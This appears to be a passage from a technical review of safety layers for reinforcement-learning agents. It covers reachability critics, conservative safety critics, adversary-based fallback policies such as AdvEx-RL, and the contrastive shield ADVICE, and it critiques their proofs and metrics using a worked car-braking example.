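Raising γ extends the horizon but makes the critic's estimates depend more on how the agent behaves later. With γ = 1, every action gets a score of 1 under the reckless driver on the track, because that driver always crashes eventually. Srinivasan and colleagues use the discount to limit how far back the failure signal travels. They describe the best γ and ε as specific to the task and environment, and recommend tuning both during pre-training because testing values on the real task would be unsafe. This is awkward for a task-agnostic layer, since a horizon that suits a slow task may be too short for a faster one in which the agent takes longer to stop.

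The threshold ε gives a designer some control over risk. In the navigation task, a narrow bridge leads between two lava pits to the goal, and random noise disturbs the agent's movements. The agent crossed the bridge with ε = 0.2 but took the long way round with ε = 0.05. However, a discount as low as 0.7 makes these values depend heavily on timing, so they are not ordinary failure probabilities.

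### Measuring the margin to failure

The recursive equation for the car's safe set comes from reachability analysis, which replaces the probability of failure with a distance from it. Let g(s) be the present margin, written l(s) earlier, and V(s) the narrowest margin ahead if the agent acts as safely as possible. The smallest margin over the whole future is either the present one or the smallest from the next step onwards. The agent's choices affect only the second, which gives

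V(s) = min{ g(s), max over a of V(s′) }.

To judge an action without knowing the dynamics, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, learn the same quantity for pairs of states and actions:

Q(s, a) = min{ g(s), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) }.

This score is high for safe actions, unlike the failure score, and the layer accepts an action if its value is zero or more. At (5, 3), braking has a value of 1 and holding speed has a value of −2.

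Taking the maximum over a′ removes much of the problem with learning from a reckless driver's data, because the value of braking at (5, 3) depends on the best action available at (7, 2), not on what the recorded driver did there. The data must still include that best action, or the network's estimate of its value is only a guess.

A margin also distinguishes between cases that have the same failure probability. If the car brakes from (5, 3), it stops with one cell to spare, and from (6, 3) it stops with none, but the failure probability is 0 in both cases. The difference matters if the brakes are slightly weaker than expected.

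Margins are useful even after failure has become unavoidable. Suppose the track continues past cell 10, so that g keeps falling. At (8, 3), a car that brakes at every step stops at cell 11, with a worst margin of −2. If it holds its speed for one step before braking, it stops at cell 14, with a worst margin of −5. The probability of failure is 1 in both cases, so only the margin distinguishes them. Zhang and colleagues use margins in this way on a humanoid robot standing near a region that represents a person. When a push is too strong for the robot to keep its balance without entering the region, it learns to fall away from it. In their simulated push test, this approach had the highest safety rate of the methods they compared.

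SQRL needs only a signal that a failure has occurred, but this approach also needs someone to supply a margin that shrinks as danger approaches. Such a margin is easy to define for hitting a wall, where it can be the distance to the wall, and much harder to define for something like upsetting a passenger. The equation also leaves out probability, so it either treats a rare disturbance as the worst case or ignores it. Estimating the probability of failure handles rare disturbances more naturally.

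### Learning the margin from data

Exact methods calculate V on a grid of states. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo et al., 2021) reports that the computation required limits these methods to systems with about five continuous variables. Reinforcement learning can handle many more, but its standard algorithms rely on the update being a contraction, which means that each update shrinks the gap between any two sets of estimates by at least a fixed factor. Repeated updates therefore converge on a single answer.

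The undiscounted reachability equation doesn't have this property. If the estimate for every state on the extended track starts at −5, the update for a stationary car at cell 0 is min{9, −5}, which is −5 again. The true value is 9, but no number of updates will correct the estimate, because the equation also has a solution in which failure is unavoidable from every state.

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, solve this with a discount:

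V(s) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min{ g(s), max over a of V(s′) }.

With γ = 0.9, the estimate for the standing car goes from −5 to −3.6, then to −2.34, and eventually to 9, because the first term keeps pulling it towards the measured margin. One can read γ as the probability that the episode continues after each step. Fisac and colleagues found that values learned this way matched exact solutions. They also learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses this kind of critic to keep vehicles from crashing.

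The solution also depends on the discount γ. For the car, it is 9 − x at speeds 0 and 1, 9 − x − γ at speed 2, and 9 − x − 2γ − γ² at speed 3.

| State | Status | γ = 0.7 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | No discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3) | safe | 2.11 | 1.39 | 1.04 | 1 |
| (6, 3) | safe | 1.11 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0 |
| (7, 3) | doomed | 0.11 | −0.61 | −0.96 | −1 |
| (9, 2) | doomed | −0.70 | −0.90 | −0.99 | −1 |
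| (9, 1) | safe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With γ = 0.7, the doomed state (7, 3) has a positive value. Raising the safety threshold above zero wouldn't fix this, because the safe state (9, 1) has a lower value than the doomed one. Once γ is above about 0.73, the value has the right sign in every state on the track. The discounted value is never lower than the true value, because it mixes in the present margin, which is at least as large. An exact solution of the discounted equation therefore never classifies a safe state as doomed, but it may classify a doomed state as safe, which is the worse error for a safety layer.

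The usual remedy is to raise γ towards 1 during training. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues instead require the agent to reach a target without failing on the way. Their discounted solution errs in the opposite direction, and they prove that it never includes a state from which the agent can't succeed. This is because an episode that ends before the agent reaches the target counts as unsuccessful, whereas if the only goal is to avoid failure, an episode that ends before the crash looks safe.

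*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar idea, but the target is a base set of states already known to be safe. A policy receives credit only when it first reaches this set, and only if it has not failed before then. The credit shrinks with the time taken. If the base set contains every standstill before cell 10 and the credit shrinks by a factor of 0.7 per step, always braking receives 0.34 from (5, 3) and nothing from (7, 3). For a fixed policy, the discount changes the size of the credit but not which states receive any. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) also criticizes some discounted methods for achieving convergence by changing what the value means. It proposes an update that converges without moving the boundary between positive and negative values.

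These methods, like SQRL, can also learn slowly, because each update passes information about a failure back only one step, along with any errors in the estimates. In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) use the worst margin that the agent experienced over a random number of future steps. They sometimes combine this margin with the critic's estimate for the state at the end of those steps. Omitting that estimate some of the time is enough to make the update converge. They trained the critic on runs in which a random disturbance pushed a humanoid robot towards danger. In simulation and on a real robot, the critic located the safe boundary and estimated the margin more accurately than one trained with one-step updates.

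However, Chen and colleagues estimate the margin that one policy will achieve, not the best margin any policy could achieve. These estimates may be wrong if an engineer replaces that policy. Their method is therefore better suited to monitoring a finished walking controller than to a safety layer meant for many tasks.

### Querying the critic or simulating the fallback

In value-based monitoring, the layer feeds the state and proposed action into the learned critic and compares the result with a threshold. This is fast and needs no model of the environment while the agent is running, but any error in the critic becomes an error in the layer. Zhang and colleagues state that their learned value is a practical estimate, not a formal certificate, because both the discount and the network's approximation errors can put the boundary in the wrong place.

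In rollout-based monitoring, the layer simulates the proposed action and then the fallback policy until the agent either fails or reaches a state known to be safe, such as a standstill. It accepts the action only if the simulated agent reaches a safe state. If the proposed action at (5, 3) is to hold speed, the simulated car moves to (8, 3), brakes and hits cell 10, so the layer rejects the action. If the proposed action is to brake, the simulated car stops at cell 8, and the layer accepts the action.

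Surviving a fixed number of simulated steps doesn't show that an action is safe, because the agent may end in a state from which it can't avoid failure, such as (8, 3).

Before the layer accepts an action, the simulation verifies an escape route that the agent can follow if the layer rejects the next proposal. If the simulation is accurate, a poor fallback policy may cause the layer to reject safe actions, but not to accept unsafe ones. Designers can therefore use a neural network they don't fully trust as the fallback policy. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues treat their learned policy as an "untrusted oracle" and check it by looking ahead in simulation, which keeps the guarantee of no violations even when the network makes mistakes.

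That guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. If the simulated brakes are stronger than the real ones, the escape route may not exist. When outcomes are random, one successful simulation shows only that the fallback can work, so the layer has to cover every disturbance the designer considers possible. It also has to finish the calculation before the agent's next action. A designer with a good model will usually do better with simulation, at least when failures are very serious. Without such a model, the layer has to rely on a learned value.

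### Overestimating risk on purpose

A critic is least reliable for actions that are rare in its training data. If it underestimates the risk of one of these, the task policy may discover that the action earns a high reward and choose it often. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, therefore train the critic to overestimate the probability of failure. Like SQRL, their method needs only a signal for failure itself. They add a term to the usual training error, so that the algorithm minimises

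α ( E over recorded actions [Q(s, a)] − E over the policy's actions [Q(s, a)] ) + ½ E[ (Q(s, a) − target)² ],

where the target comes from a Bellman equation like SQRL's, and α sets the strength of the bias. The new term lowers the scores of actions in the records and raises the scores of actions that the current policy would choose. It comes from conservative Q-learning, a method for learning from fixed datasets that underestimates the return of unfamiliar actions. Here the sign is reversed, because a high score now means danger.

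The effect is easiest to see if the critic is a simple table with one score for each state and action. Setting the derivative to zero gives

Q(s, a) = target + α ( π(a | s) / β(a | s) − 1 ),

where β(a | s) is the action's share of the records in that state. With α = 0.1, an action that the policy chooses four times as often as it appears in the records scores 0.3 too high. An action that the policy chooses half as often as it appears scores 0.05 too low. Averaged over the policy's own choices, the bias is never negative, but the method doesn't overestimate the risk of every single action.

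When the agent acts, it draws up to 100 actions from its policy in search of one that scores below the threshold. If none passes, it takes the one with the lowest score. The threshold itself changes during training:

ε = (1 − γ)(χ − recent failure rate),

where χ is the probability of failure that the designer allows per episode. In the main experiments χ was 0.03. If more than 3% of recent episodes ended in failure, ε becomes negative. Since no probability is below zero, the agent then has to take the lowest-scoring action it can find until the failure rate falls.

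Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks. In two, the agent steered through a maze with traps; in two others, a robot arm pushed a block; and in the last, a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. The method reduced the rate of catastrophic failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, and earned similar or higher rewards. One of those earlier methods also had a safety critic, but estimated uncertainty from disagreement among several networks. It eventually brought failures close to zero as well, but took longer. Each result came from only four random seeds, so small differences between methods are unreliable.

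A stricter χ reduced failures but slowed learning of the task. Even with χ = 0, the agent failed quite a few times, mostly early in training, when the critic was still inaccurate. The average fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes.

They also prove an upper bound on the failure probability after each policy update. The bound starts at χ, rises with sampling error and the size of the policy change, and falls as overestimation increases. With γ = 0.99, it multiplies the policy-change term by 9,900 and the overestimation by only 100, so successive policies would have to be almost identical for the bound to stay near χ. The experiments therefore provide better evidence than the proof does that the method works at practical training speeds.

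In these experiments, the critic learned alongside the task policy, and its target was calculated as if this policy would choose the later actions. The method therefore makes learning one task safer but does not yet provide a safety layer that can be reused across tasks. SQRL moves the early failures into a separate pre-training phase, and a designer could add the conservative term there too. The layer would then estimate a higher risk of failure for actions that pre-training had not covered, but it would also raise more false alarms when a new task requires those actions.

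## Training an agent to fail and learning from its behaviour

A conservative critic makes up for missing examples of failure by treating unfamiliar actions as dangerous. A designer with a simulator can instead train a second agent to cause the failures. *Adversarial Behavior Exclusion for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rahman, Liu and Alqahtani, 2023) builds an entire safety layer this way. Its method, AdvEx-RL, first trains an adversary, a policy that tries to violate the safety constraints as much as it can. It then trains a fallback policy to behave as differently from the adversary as possible. While the agent is running, the adversary's critic determines when the fallback policy takes over.

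Training an adversary to fail provides plenty of unsafe examples because, unlike an ordinary agent, it fails more often as it improves. It learns from a cost signal alone, without human labels, recorded crashes or the task's reward. But it has to fail repeatedly, so AdvEx-RL is practical only where failures do little harm.

The adversary has to seek high safety cost directly, because an agent can do badly at its task without doing anything unsafe. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) reports an attack that was designed to lower a trained agent's reward but left its safety cost within the allowed limit.

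### Training the adversary

Rahman and colleagues train the adversary with soft actor-critic, the algorithm that SQRL uses for exploration. It maximises

E[ Σ c(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π_adv(· | sₜ)) ],

where c is the cost of a safety violation and H is the entropy of the adversary's choice, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over its actions. The weight α sets how much this variety is worth. Without the entropy term, the adversary could settle on one quick way to crash and repeat it.

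The adversary's critic estimates the cost that follows an action if the adversary also chooses every later action. In the standard form with a discount γ, the equations are

Q_adv(s, a) = c(s) + γ E[ V_adv(s′) ],

V_adv(s) = E[ Q_adv(s, a) − α log π_adv(a | s) ].

A perfectly trained adversary then chooses each action with probability

π_adv(a | s) = exp( (Q_adv(s, a) − V_adv(s)) / α ).

The adversary chooses actions with higher expected cost more often. With α = 0.1, for example, it is about seven times as likely to choose an action as one whose expected cost is 0.2 lower.

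### Learning the fallback policy

To measure how far the fallback policy π_safe differs from the adversary, Rahman and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows when the fallback policy chooses actions that the adversary would rarely take. Over an episode in which the fallback policy acts, it is

D = E[ Σ ( log π_safe(aₜ | sₜ) − log π_adv(aₜ | sₜ) ) ].

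The original objective is simply to maximise D. Rahman and colleagues then revise it, because they want the fallback policy to bring the agent back to a safe state as well as to differ from the adversary. The revised objective includes an estimate, Q_est(s, a), of the cost still to come, which the fallback policy should keep low. The training target for this estimate is

c(s) + γ Q_adv(s′, a′),

where a′ is the fallback policy's action in the next state, s′. The estimate therefore assumes that the fallback policy acts for one more step and that the adversary then takes control.

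The published form of the revised objective is

maximise E[ log π_safe(a | s) − ( Q_est(s, a) − log π_adv(a | s) ) ].

This formula probably has a sign error. In the divergence, log π_adv has a minus sign, but here it has a plus, so the formula rewards actions that the adversary favours. Rahman and colleagues describe the objective as keeping the fallback policy away from the adversary while lowering the expected cost, which the expression log π_safe − log π_adv − Q_est would do.

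The fallback policy also needs training in dangerous states, which a cautious policy would rarely reach on its own. The algorithm therefore generates demonstration runs with the adversary, the task policy or random actions, and trains the fallback policy starting from states along these runs. When the task policy generates the runs, the task influences the fallback policy's starting states but not its objective.

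While the agent runs, the layer computes Q_adv(s, a) for each action that the task policy proposes. If the score is above a threshold, the layer executes the fallback policy's action instead. With this method, the designer doesn't need to train the separate safety critic that SQRL requires. The right threshold differs between environments, and Rahman and colleagues choose each one with a sensitivity test.

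### Whether being different from the worst policy makes an agent safe

Rahman and colleagues present a theorem in support of this design. It states that increasing the divergence between the adversary and any other policy can reduce that policy's probability of an unsafe episode. They make three assumptions:

1. If a safe state has an unsafe neighbour, some action in the safe state has a positive probability of leading there.
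2. The adversary has explored the environment sufficiently and is optimal.
3. Every state has at least one action that can lead to a safe neighbouring state.

The third assumption fails at (8, 3) on the track, as the similar assumption in SQRL's proof did. The second is hard to satisfy in practice. If an environment has both a quick and a slow way to fail, an adversary that gets more reward from the quick one has less incentive to learn the slow one, and its critic will be less reliable for slow failures.

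The proof is also weak. One step uses an inequality of the form

log p ≥ E[cost] − D,

where p is the adversary's probability of an unsafe episode, and the expected cost is that of the policy under comparison. Rahman and colleagues take it to mean that the cost falls as D grows. But rearranging it gives E[cost] ≤ log p + D, so a larger divergence actually raises the upper limit on the cost.

Whether the idea works depends on the kind of adversary. Suppose the adversary always takes the worst action. At (7, 2), it accelerates and hits cell 10 at once. Holding speed leads to the doomed state (9, 2), and braking leads safely to (8, 1). The adversary gives both actions a probability of zero, so both are infinitely different from its behaviour. Training a fallback policy only to differ from this adversary therefore doesn't favour braking over holding speed.

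A maximum-entropy adversary ranks all the actions, which makes the idea much more plausible. The formula for its probabilities gives

−log π_adv(a | s) = ( V_adv(s) − Q_adv(s, a) ) / α.

In any given state, the action least like the adversary's behaviour is therefore the one with the lowest expected cost. Without discounting, a similar result holds for whole episodes. Each Q_adv is the present cost plus the adversary's expected value in the next state, so almost all the values cancel in the sum. If the value is zero once the episode ends, what remains is

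D = ( V_adv(s₀) − E[total cost] ) / α − entropy of the fallback policy's choices.

The fallback policy can't change V_adv(s₀), the adversary's value at the start. Maximising D therefore means minimising a combination of cost and randomness.

This supports AdvEx-RL's principle but also makes the adversary seem needlessly indirect, since a designer could train the fallback policy to minimise cost directly. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) describes a layer that does this, using a learned model of the game to predict the cost of each step and training a backup policy to keep the expected total low. Any advantage of training a policy to differ from an adversary instead probably comes from the dangerous states that the adversary visits.

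Discounting weakens the result because the values no longer cancel completely, and D then includes a bonus for being in dangerous states, where the adversary's value is high. With γ = 0.7, α = 0.05 and a cost of 1 for a crash, the adversary would stand still about 25% of the time at cell 0 but only 1.5% at cell 9. Each step of standing still therefore adds 1.4 to the divergence at cell 0 and 4.2 at cell 9, so a policy that maximises the total would wait right next to the danger. The revised objective probably avoids this, because it compares the actions available in each state instead of adding up divergence over the episode.

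Divergence can also be misleading when actions are continuous. Suppose the adversary's steering angle follows a bell curve. A policy with the same average angle and a tenth of the spread has a divergence of 1.8 from the adversary. A policy with the same spread as the adversary would have to move its average by 1.9 standard deviations to reach the same divergence. Yet the policy with the narrow spread chooses angles close to the adversary's average more consistently than the adversary does. Greater divergence therefore does not guarantee that an arbitrary policy is safer, so the cost estimate in the revised objective is important.

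### What the adversary's critic measures

The adversary's critic measures how soon the agent could fail if it tried to, but a safety layer needs a measure of whether the agent can still avoid failure.

At (5, 3), braking takes the car to (7, 2), and holding speed takes it to the doomed state (8, 3). From either state, the adversary can crash the car on its next move. With a crash cost of 1 and no entropy bonus, an action scores γⁿ if the adversary then crashes the car on move n, counting the action as the first move. With γ = 0.7, braking and holding speed both score 0.7² = 0.49, so no threshold lets the layer block holding speed, which is fatal, without also blocking braking, which is safe.

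The critic trained on a reckless driver's records gave the same two scores, but better data would have helped it. The adversary's critic is supposed to learn these scores, so more training won't separate them.

The entropy bonus doesn't reliably help either. With α = 0.05, holding speed scores 0.51 and braking 0.49, which is the right order. With α = 0.2, braking scores 0.61 and holding speed 0.59, because the adversary has more ways to vary its behaviour from (7, 2).

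The target for Q_est does differ between the two actions, because the fallback policy acts for one step before the adversary takes over. If the car brakes at (5, 3) and the fallback policy brakes again, the car reaches (8, 1), and the adversary crashes it on the third move. If the car holds its speed, it crashes on the second move even though the fallback policy brakes. The target is 0.34 for braking and 0.49 for holding speed, so the fallback policy learns to brake.

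| State and action | Status of the action | Adversary's critic, used by the runtime check | Target for Q_est, used to train the fallback policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3), brake | safe | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| (5, 3), hold speed | unsafe | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| (4, 3), hold speed | unsafe | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| (6, 3), brake | safe | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| (8, 0), move to cell 9 | safe | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| (8, 0), stand still | safe | 0.34 | 0.24 |

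The target for Q_est is useful for comparing actions in the same state, but it would not work as a runtime check. Holding speed at (4, 3) is fatal and braking at (6, 3) is safe, yet both have a target of 0.34, because one extra step of lookahead is not enough to tell whether the car can stop. Replacing Q_adv with Q_est in the target would fix this. Repeated updates would then estimate the cost of following the fallback policy from then on, which is the quantity a safety layer needs.

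A designer can still choose a threshold that prevents every crash on the track. Of the 40 combinations of position and new speed, 10 are unsafe, and all of them score at least 0.49. A threshold of 0.4 rejects all 10, along with 5 of the 30 safe combinations. A threshold of 0.6 rejects no safe combinations but allows 4 of the unsafe ones.

Some false alarms are harmless because the fallback policy would take the same action. Others stop the agent from doing its task. With a threshold of 0.4, a car standing at cell 8 can never move to cell 9, because the layer rejects the move each time and the fallback policy keeps the car where it is. False alarms are likely to be a bigger problem for an agent that takes a long time to stop. If a ship needs ten steps to avoid a collision, the threshold has to be low enough to reject actions after which an adversary would need ten steps to cause a collision.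 The layer would then also reject many safe manoeuvres in a harbour.

On the other hand, knowing how soon the agent could fail is useful if something else might take control of it. A car at cell 9 is safe as long as the layer works, but an attacker can crash it with a single action. An early intervention threshold keeps the agent further from such states. This may partly explain why AdvEx-RL does well in tests that tamper with the agent's actions.

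### How AdvEx-RL performed

Rahman and colleagues tested the method in a maze, two navigation environments and Safety Gym, another collection of simulated robot tasks. In the maze and navigation environments, the agent has to reach a goal without hitting walls, obstacles or boundaries. They compared AdvEx-RL with seven methods: SQRL, Recovery RL, a soft actor-critic agent with no safety measures, and four methods that include safety in the task policy's objective.

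They disturbed the agents' actions at various rates, either randomly or with actions chosen to cause harm. In Navigation 1, they also changed the dynamics, including air resistance and noise, so that the test environment varied ten times as much as the training environment. They averaged each result over 100 test episodes.

Without disturbances, all the comparison methods were safe. As the disturbances became more frequent, most of them got much worse, especially when the actions were chosen to cause harm. AdvEx-RL kept a safety score above 75% and outperformed the others, although changes in the dynamics affected it too. Recovery RL came second. The ordinary agent also did reasonably well, which Rahman and colleagues attribute to the natural robustness of soft actor-critic.

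The safety score is easy to misread because an episode that ends in a violation still scores the share of the maximum episode length that the agent survived. An episode without a violation scores 100%. If episodes last up to 100 steps and the agent crashes at step 75 every time, it scores about 75%, although no episode was safe. An average of 75% could mean that anywhere from 25% to 100% of episodes ended in failure. The lower bound is 25% because a failed episode can't score less than zero. The paper's abstract describes the 75% figure as an average, but its results section calls it a minimum.

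For most safety-critical uses, the proportion of episodes with a failure would be more informative than the survival score. The survival score suits comparisons under heavy attack, where nearly every agent fails eventually, but an agent can raise its score by delaying a crash. The score also depends on the maximum episode length the experimenters choose.

A second measure, "success-safety", multiplies the safety score by a factor based on how close the agent ends up to the goal. This factor is 1 at the edge of the zone that counts as reaching the goal and greater than 1 inside it, so an agent can have a high success-safety score despite a lower safety score. AdvEx-RL scored over 80% on success-safety.

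Rahman and colleagues also looked for deadlocks, in which the task policy keeps returning to a dangerous state and the fallback policy keeps moving the agent away. They searched for repeating cycles with a 20-step look-ahead over 100,000 test episodes and found none in any environment. This is reassuring for these environments, but they found no deadlocks with the comparison methods either, so the experiment doesn't show how reliably the search would detect one. They note that a deadlock can be useful, because an expensive robot that is stuck is safe until someone rescues it.

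Their last experiment tested whether people can understand the layer. They showed 41 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk graphs of the agent's behaviour in Navigation 2 and asked eight questions. More than 80% correctly identified the agent's likely actions in each case. About 70% correctly judged whether an agent under attack would end up in danger when it had no fallback policy, and about 85% when it had one. The workers did worse on questions about why the agent failed or succeeded. About 73% understood the fallback policy's overall effect. The study had no comparison group with a different safety method, so it mainly shows that people could read the graphs.

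### Attacking and patching a finished policy

After AdvEx-RL, the same research group published *Task-Agnostic Safety for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and then *xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), a tool for explaining and repairing trained agents. *xSRL* summarises an agent's behaviour as a graph. Each node is a group of similar states, and each edge is an action with the probability of moving to another group. Two critics add estimates of future reward and risk.

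A developer can use the graph to find where a policy is vulnerable. The developer records 500 episodes, picks the states with the highest estimated risk, and runs another 500 episodes in which AdvEx-RL's adversary sometimes chooses the action in those states. The developer then compares the two graphs. In Navigation 2, attacking half of the high-risk states reduced an ordinary agent's safety score by about 72%. The developer can then add AdvEx-RL's fallback policy without retraining the task policy.

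To fix this, Shefin and colleagues replace AdvEx-RL's runtime check with a critic that estimates the future cost if the task policy keeps acting, rather than if an adversary takes over. If the task policy is a careful driver, the new critic gives the two actions at (5, 3) different scores. But its scores apply to only one task policy, so each new task policy needs a new critic. This makes the check depend on the task, although the fallback policy it activates is still task-agnostic.

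The agent with AdvEx-RL's fallback policy withstood the attacks better than agents using SQRL or Recovery RL. However, the comparison favours AdvEx-RL because its fallback policy had learned to differ from the adversary that carried out the attacks. A fairer test would also include an adversary that none of the methods had trained with.

Shefin and colleagues also ran studies with 270 participants, divided into nine groups of 30. With the full explanations, participants answered 81.1% of questions correctly about the agent with AdvEx-RL's fallback policy, 78.9% about the one with Recovery RL and 72.2% about the one with SQRL. The gap between AdvEx-RL and Recovery RL is two correct answers in 90. 70% of participants correctly judged the agent with AdvEx-RL's fallback policy to be safer than an unprotected one, compared with 90% for Recovery RL. The studies therefore provide little evidence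 that AdvEx-RL is easier to understand than other layers with a separate fallback policy.

### Other ways to use an adversary

AdvEx-RL keeps its adversary out of the task policy's training. More commonly, the adversary interferes during that training so that the task policy learns to cope. *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests this approach with an adversary that maximises total cost. The resulting policies were robustly safe in some cases, including two tasks with a four-legged robot. In some cases, including one of those two tasks, they were also overcautious and earned less reward. The adversary was absent from the final tests, so the policies learned this caution in training. The protection is also part of the task policy, so every new task requires the adversarial training again.

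An adversary may also find failures that are irrelevant in practice. *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies* (2020) discusses adversaries that control another vehicle on the road. In one earlier experiment, the adversary drove into the target vehicle from behind at high speed. Such a crash is extremely hard to avoid and is weak evidence of how well the target drives, because the adversary would be at fault. AdvEx-RL has less of this problem because its adversary controls the agent itself, and so finds only failures that the agent could cause. But a sensible task policy might never come near many of those failures.

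*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) trains a driving policy against an adversary that makes the environment more dangerous. To deal with implausible failures, its method, ADV-0, limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the adversary and a realistic reference model. AdvEx-RL instead increases the divergence, to keep its fallback policy away from the adversary.

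The paper proves that if the policy's expected cost against the adversary is at most δ, its expected cost in the real environment is at most

δ + ( √2 γ C_max / (1 − γ)² ) √(E[D_KL]),

where C_max is the largest possible cost in one step and D_KL is the adversary's divergence from the reference model. This is a more cautious claim than AdvEx-RL's theorem, since the limit becomes weaker as the adversary becomes less realistic. But it is very loose at ordinary settings. With γ = 0.99 and C_max = 1, the factor in front of the square root is about 14,000, while the total discounted cost can never exceed 100. The bound therefore says nothing useful unless the average divergence is below about 0.00005, which would leave the adversary almost no room to make the environment more dangerous.

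## Learning features that distinguish safe from unsafe situations

The critics described so far compute a score directly from a state and an action. Some methods first learn to represent each situation as a list of numbers, called features, that separates safe situations from unsafe ones. A safety layer can then classify a new situation by where its features fall. This is attractive when failures are rare, or when the agent's input comes from a camera, since no single pixel reveals much about danger.

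### Grouping similar situations

Contrastive learning trains a network on pairs of labelled examples. The network maps each example to a point, and the loss depends on the distance d between the two points in a pair:

- d², if the examples have the same label;
- max(0, m − d²), if they have different labels.

The first rule pulls similar examples together, and the second pushes different ones apart until their squared distance reaches m. Suppose m is 9 and the network places two safe examples at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and an unsafe one at (2, 0). The safe pair has a loss of 2, and the two safe-unsafe pairs have losses of 5 and 7. If training moves the unsafe example to (4, 0), the losses for both safe-unsafe pairs fall to zero.

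Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning In Black-Box Environments Via Adaptive Shielding*, build a safety layer called ADVICE on this principle. It requires no model of the environment and no cost signal, only a record of how each episode ended. The method has three stages:

1. The agent trains for 1,000 episodes without protection. ADVICE labels an action unsafe if it led immediately to a failure. It labels an action safe if it was the first of an episode or led immediately to the goal. It discards everything else.
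2. A network called an autoencoder compresses each labelled state and action into two numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original from them. In the simplest test task, the original has 34 numbers. The training loss adds the reconstruction error to 1.25 times the contrastive loss.
3. When the task policy proposes an action, ADVICE encodes it together with the current state and finds the five nearest labelled records. It accepts the action if at least K of them are safe. K starts at 4.

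Pairing makes good use of a few failures. With 100 crashes and 1,000 safe records, the network can train on 100,000 pairs of one crash and one safe record, but these pairs contain no information about kinds of crash that never happened.

### How the distance rule errs

Suppose the trained network places five safe records at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 2), and five unsafe ones at (4, 0), (5, 0), (4, 1), (5, 1) and (5, 2). Every safe record is at least 3 away from every unsafe one, so with m = 9 the clusters are as far apart as the loss requires. The table gives the decision for four new actions.

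| Where the new action falls | Safe records among the five nearest | K = 3 | K = 4 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 5 | accept | accept | accept |
| (1.8, 0.5) | 4 | accept | accept | reject |
| (2.4, 0.5) | 3 | accept | reject | reject |
| (−6, 3) | 5 | accept | accept | accept |

The first action is in the middle of the safe cluster, so the decision is easy. The next two lie between the clusters, where the network had no labelled examples. K = 4 produces a miss if the action at (1.8, 0.5) is really unsafe and a false alarm if the one at (2.4, 0.5) is really safe, and if both are true, no value of K classifies both actions correctly.

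The action at (−6, 3) is more than six units from any record, so it probably belongs to a situation unlike any the agent has met. The rule accepts it anyway because it counts the nearest neighbours without checking how near they are.

Bethell and colleagues prove that the probability of misclassifying an action is at most

exp(−g² / 2σ²),

where g is the smallest distance between a safe and an unsafe record, and σ² is the variance of random noise in the encoding. With g = 3 and σ = 1, the bound is about 1%. However, the proof assumes that a new action is closer to its own cluster than to the other by about g. At (2.4, 0.5), the two distances differ by only 0.19. The bound therefore covers actions that resemble the records and leaves out the ones that are hard to classify.

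The labels cause a further problem because they account for only one step ahead. On the track, holding speed at (5, 3) takes the car to (8, 3), where failure is unavoidable but has not yet happened. ADVICE discards that record. It labels braking at (8, 3) unsafe, although by then no action would help. If an episode starts at (5, 3), holding speed is its first action and gets the label "safe". This labelling is reasonable for a robot that starts each episode away from obstacles and can stop quickly. A heavy vehicle would need an earlier warning, and it would get one only if the fatal action happened to fall near the unsafe cluster.

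The labels also depend partly on the task, because reaching the goal counts as evidence of safety. In one test task, pressing the wrong button ended the episode as a failure. The task determines which button is wrong, so a safety layer trained on it would learn some of the task as well as what is dangerous.

### Adjusting the threshold to recent crashes

After each episode, ADVICE compares r, the share of the last three episodes that ended in a crash, with q, the same share for the last 25. If r is above q + √(q(1 − q)), K goes up by one, to at most 5. If r is below q − √(q(1 − q)), K goes down by one, to at least 3. When the latest episode is the only one of the 25 to end in a crash, r is 0.33 and the upper limit is 0.24, so K goes up and the layer becomes stricter.

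As printed, the rule for relaxing hardly ever applies. The lower limit is above zero only if q is above one half, so K could fall only after a period in which most episodes ended in a crash. In an example run in the paper, however, K falls 11 episodes after a crash, when r equals the lower limit, which doesn't match the formula. The program therefore seems to relax after a series of episodes without crashes, which is a more sensible rule.

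Adjusting K may not matter much. Bethell and colleagues tried six combinations of window lengths. Some changed K more than 100 times per run and others only two or three times, but all averaged between 50 and 58 violations.

The tests of ADVICE used a simulated car with distance sensors in Safety Gymnasium, where a collision ended the episode. Once active, the layer cut violations by about half, and the agent reached its goals about as often as with other methods. The agent earned somewhat less reward because it learned to drive around a wall of obstacles instead of through the gaps. Each result is an average of only three runs.

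The main comparison starts at episode 1,000, so it leaves out the crashes that occurred while ADVICE was collecting its examples. Switching on the safety layer earlier avoids some of those crashes but makes the layer less effective afterwards. ADVICE needed 12 to 24 hours of computation per run, compared with three to five for the other methods.

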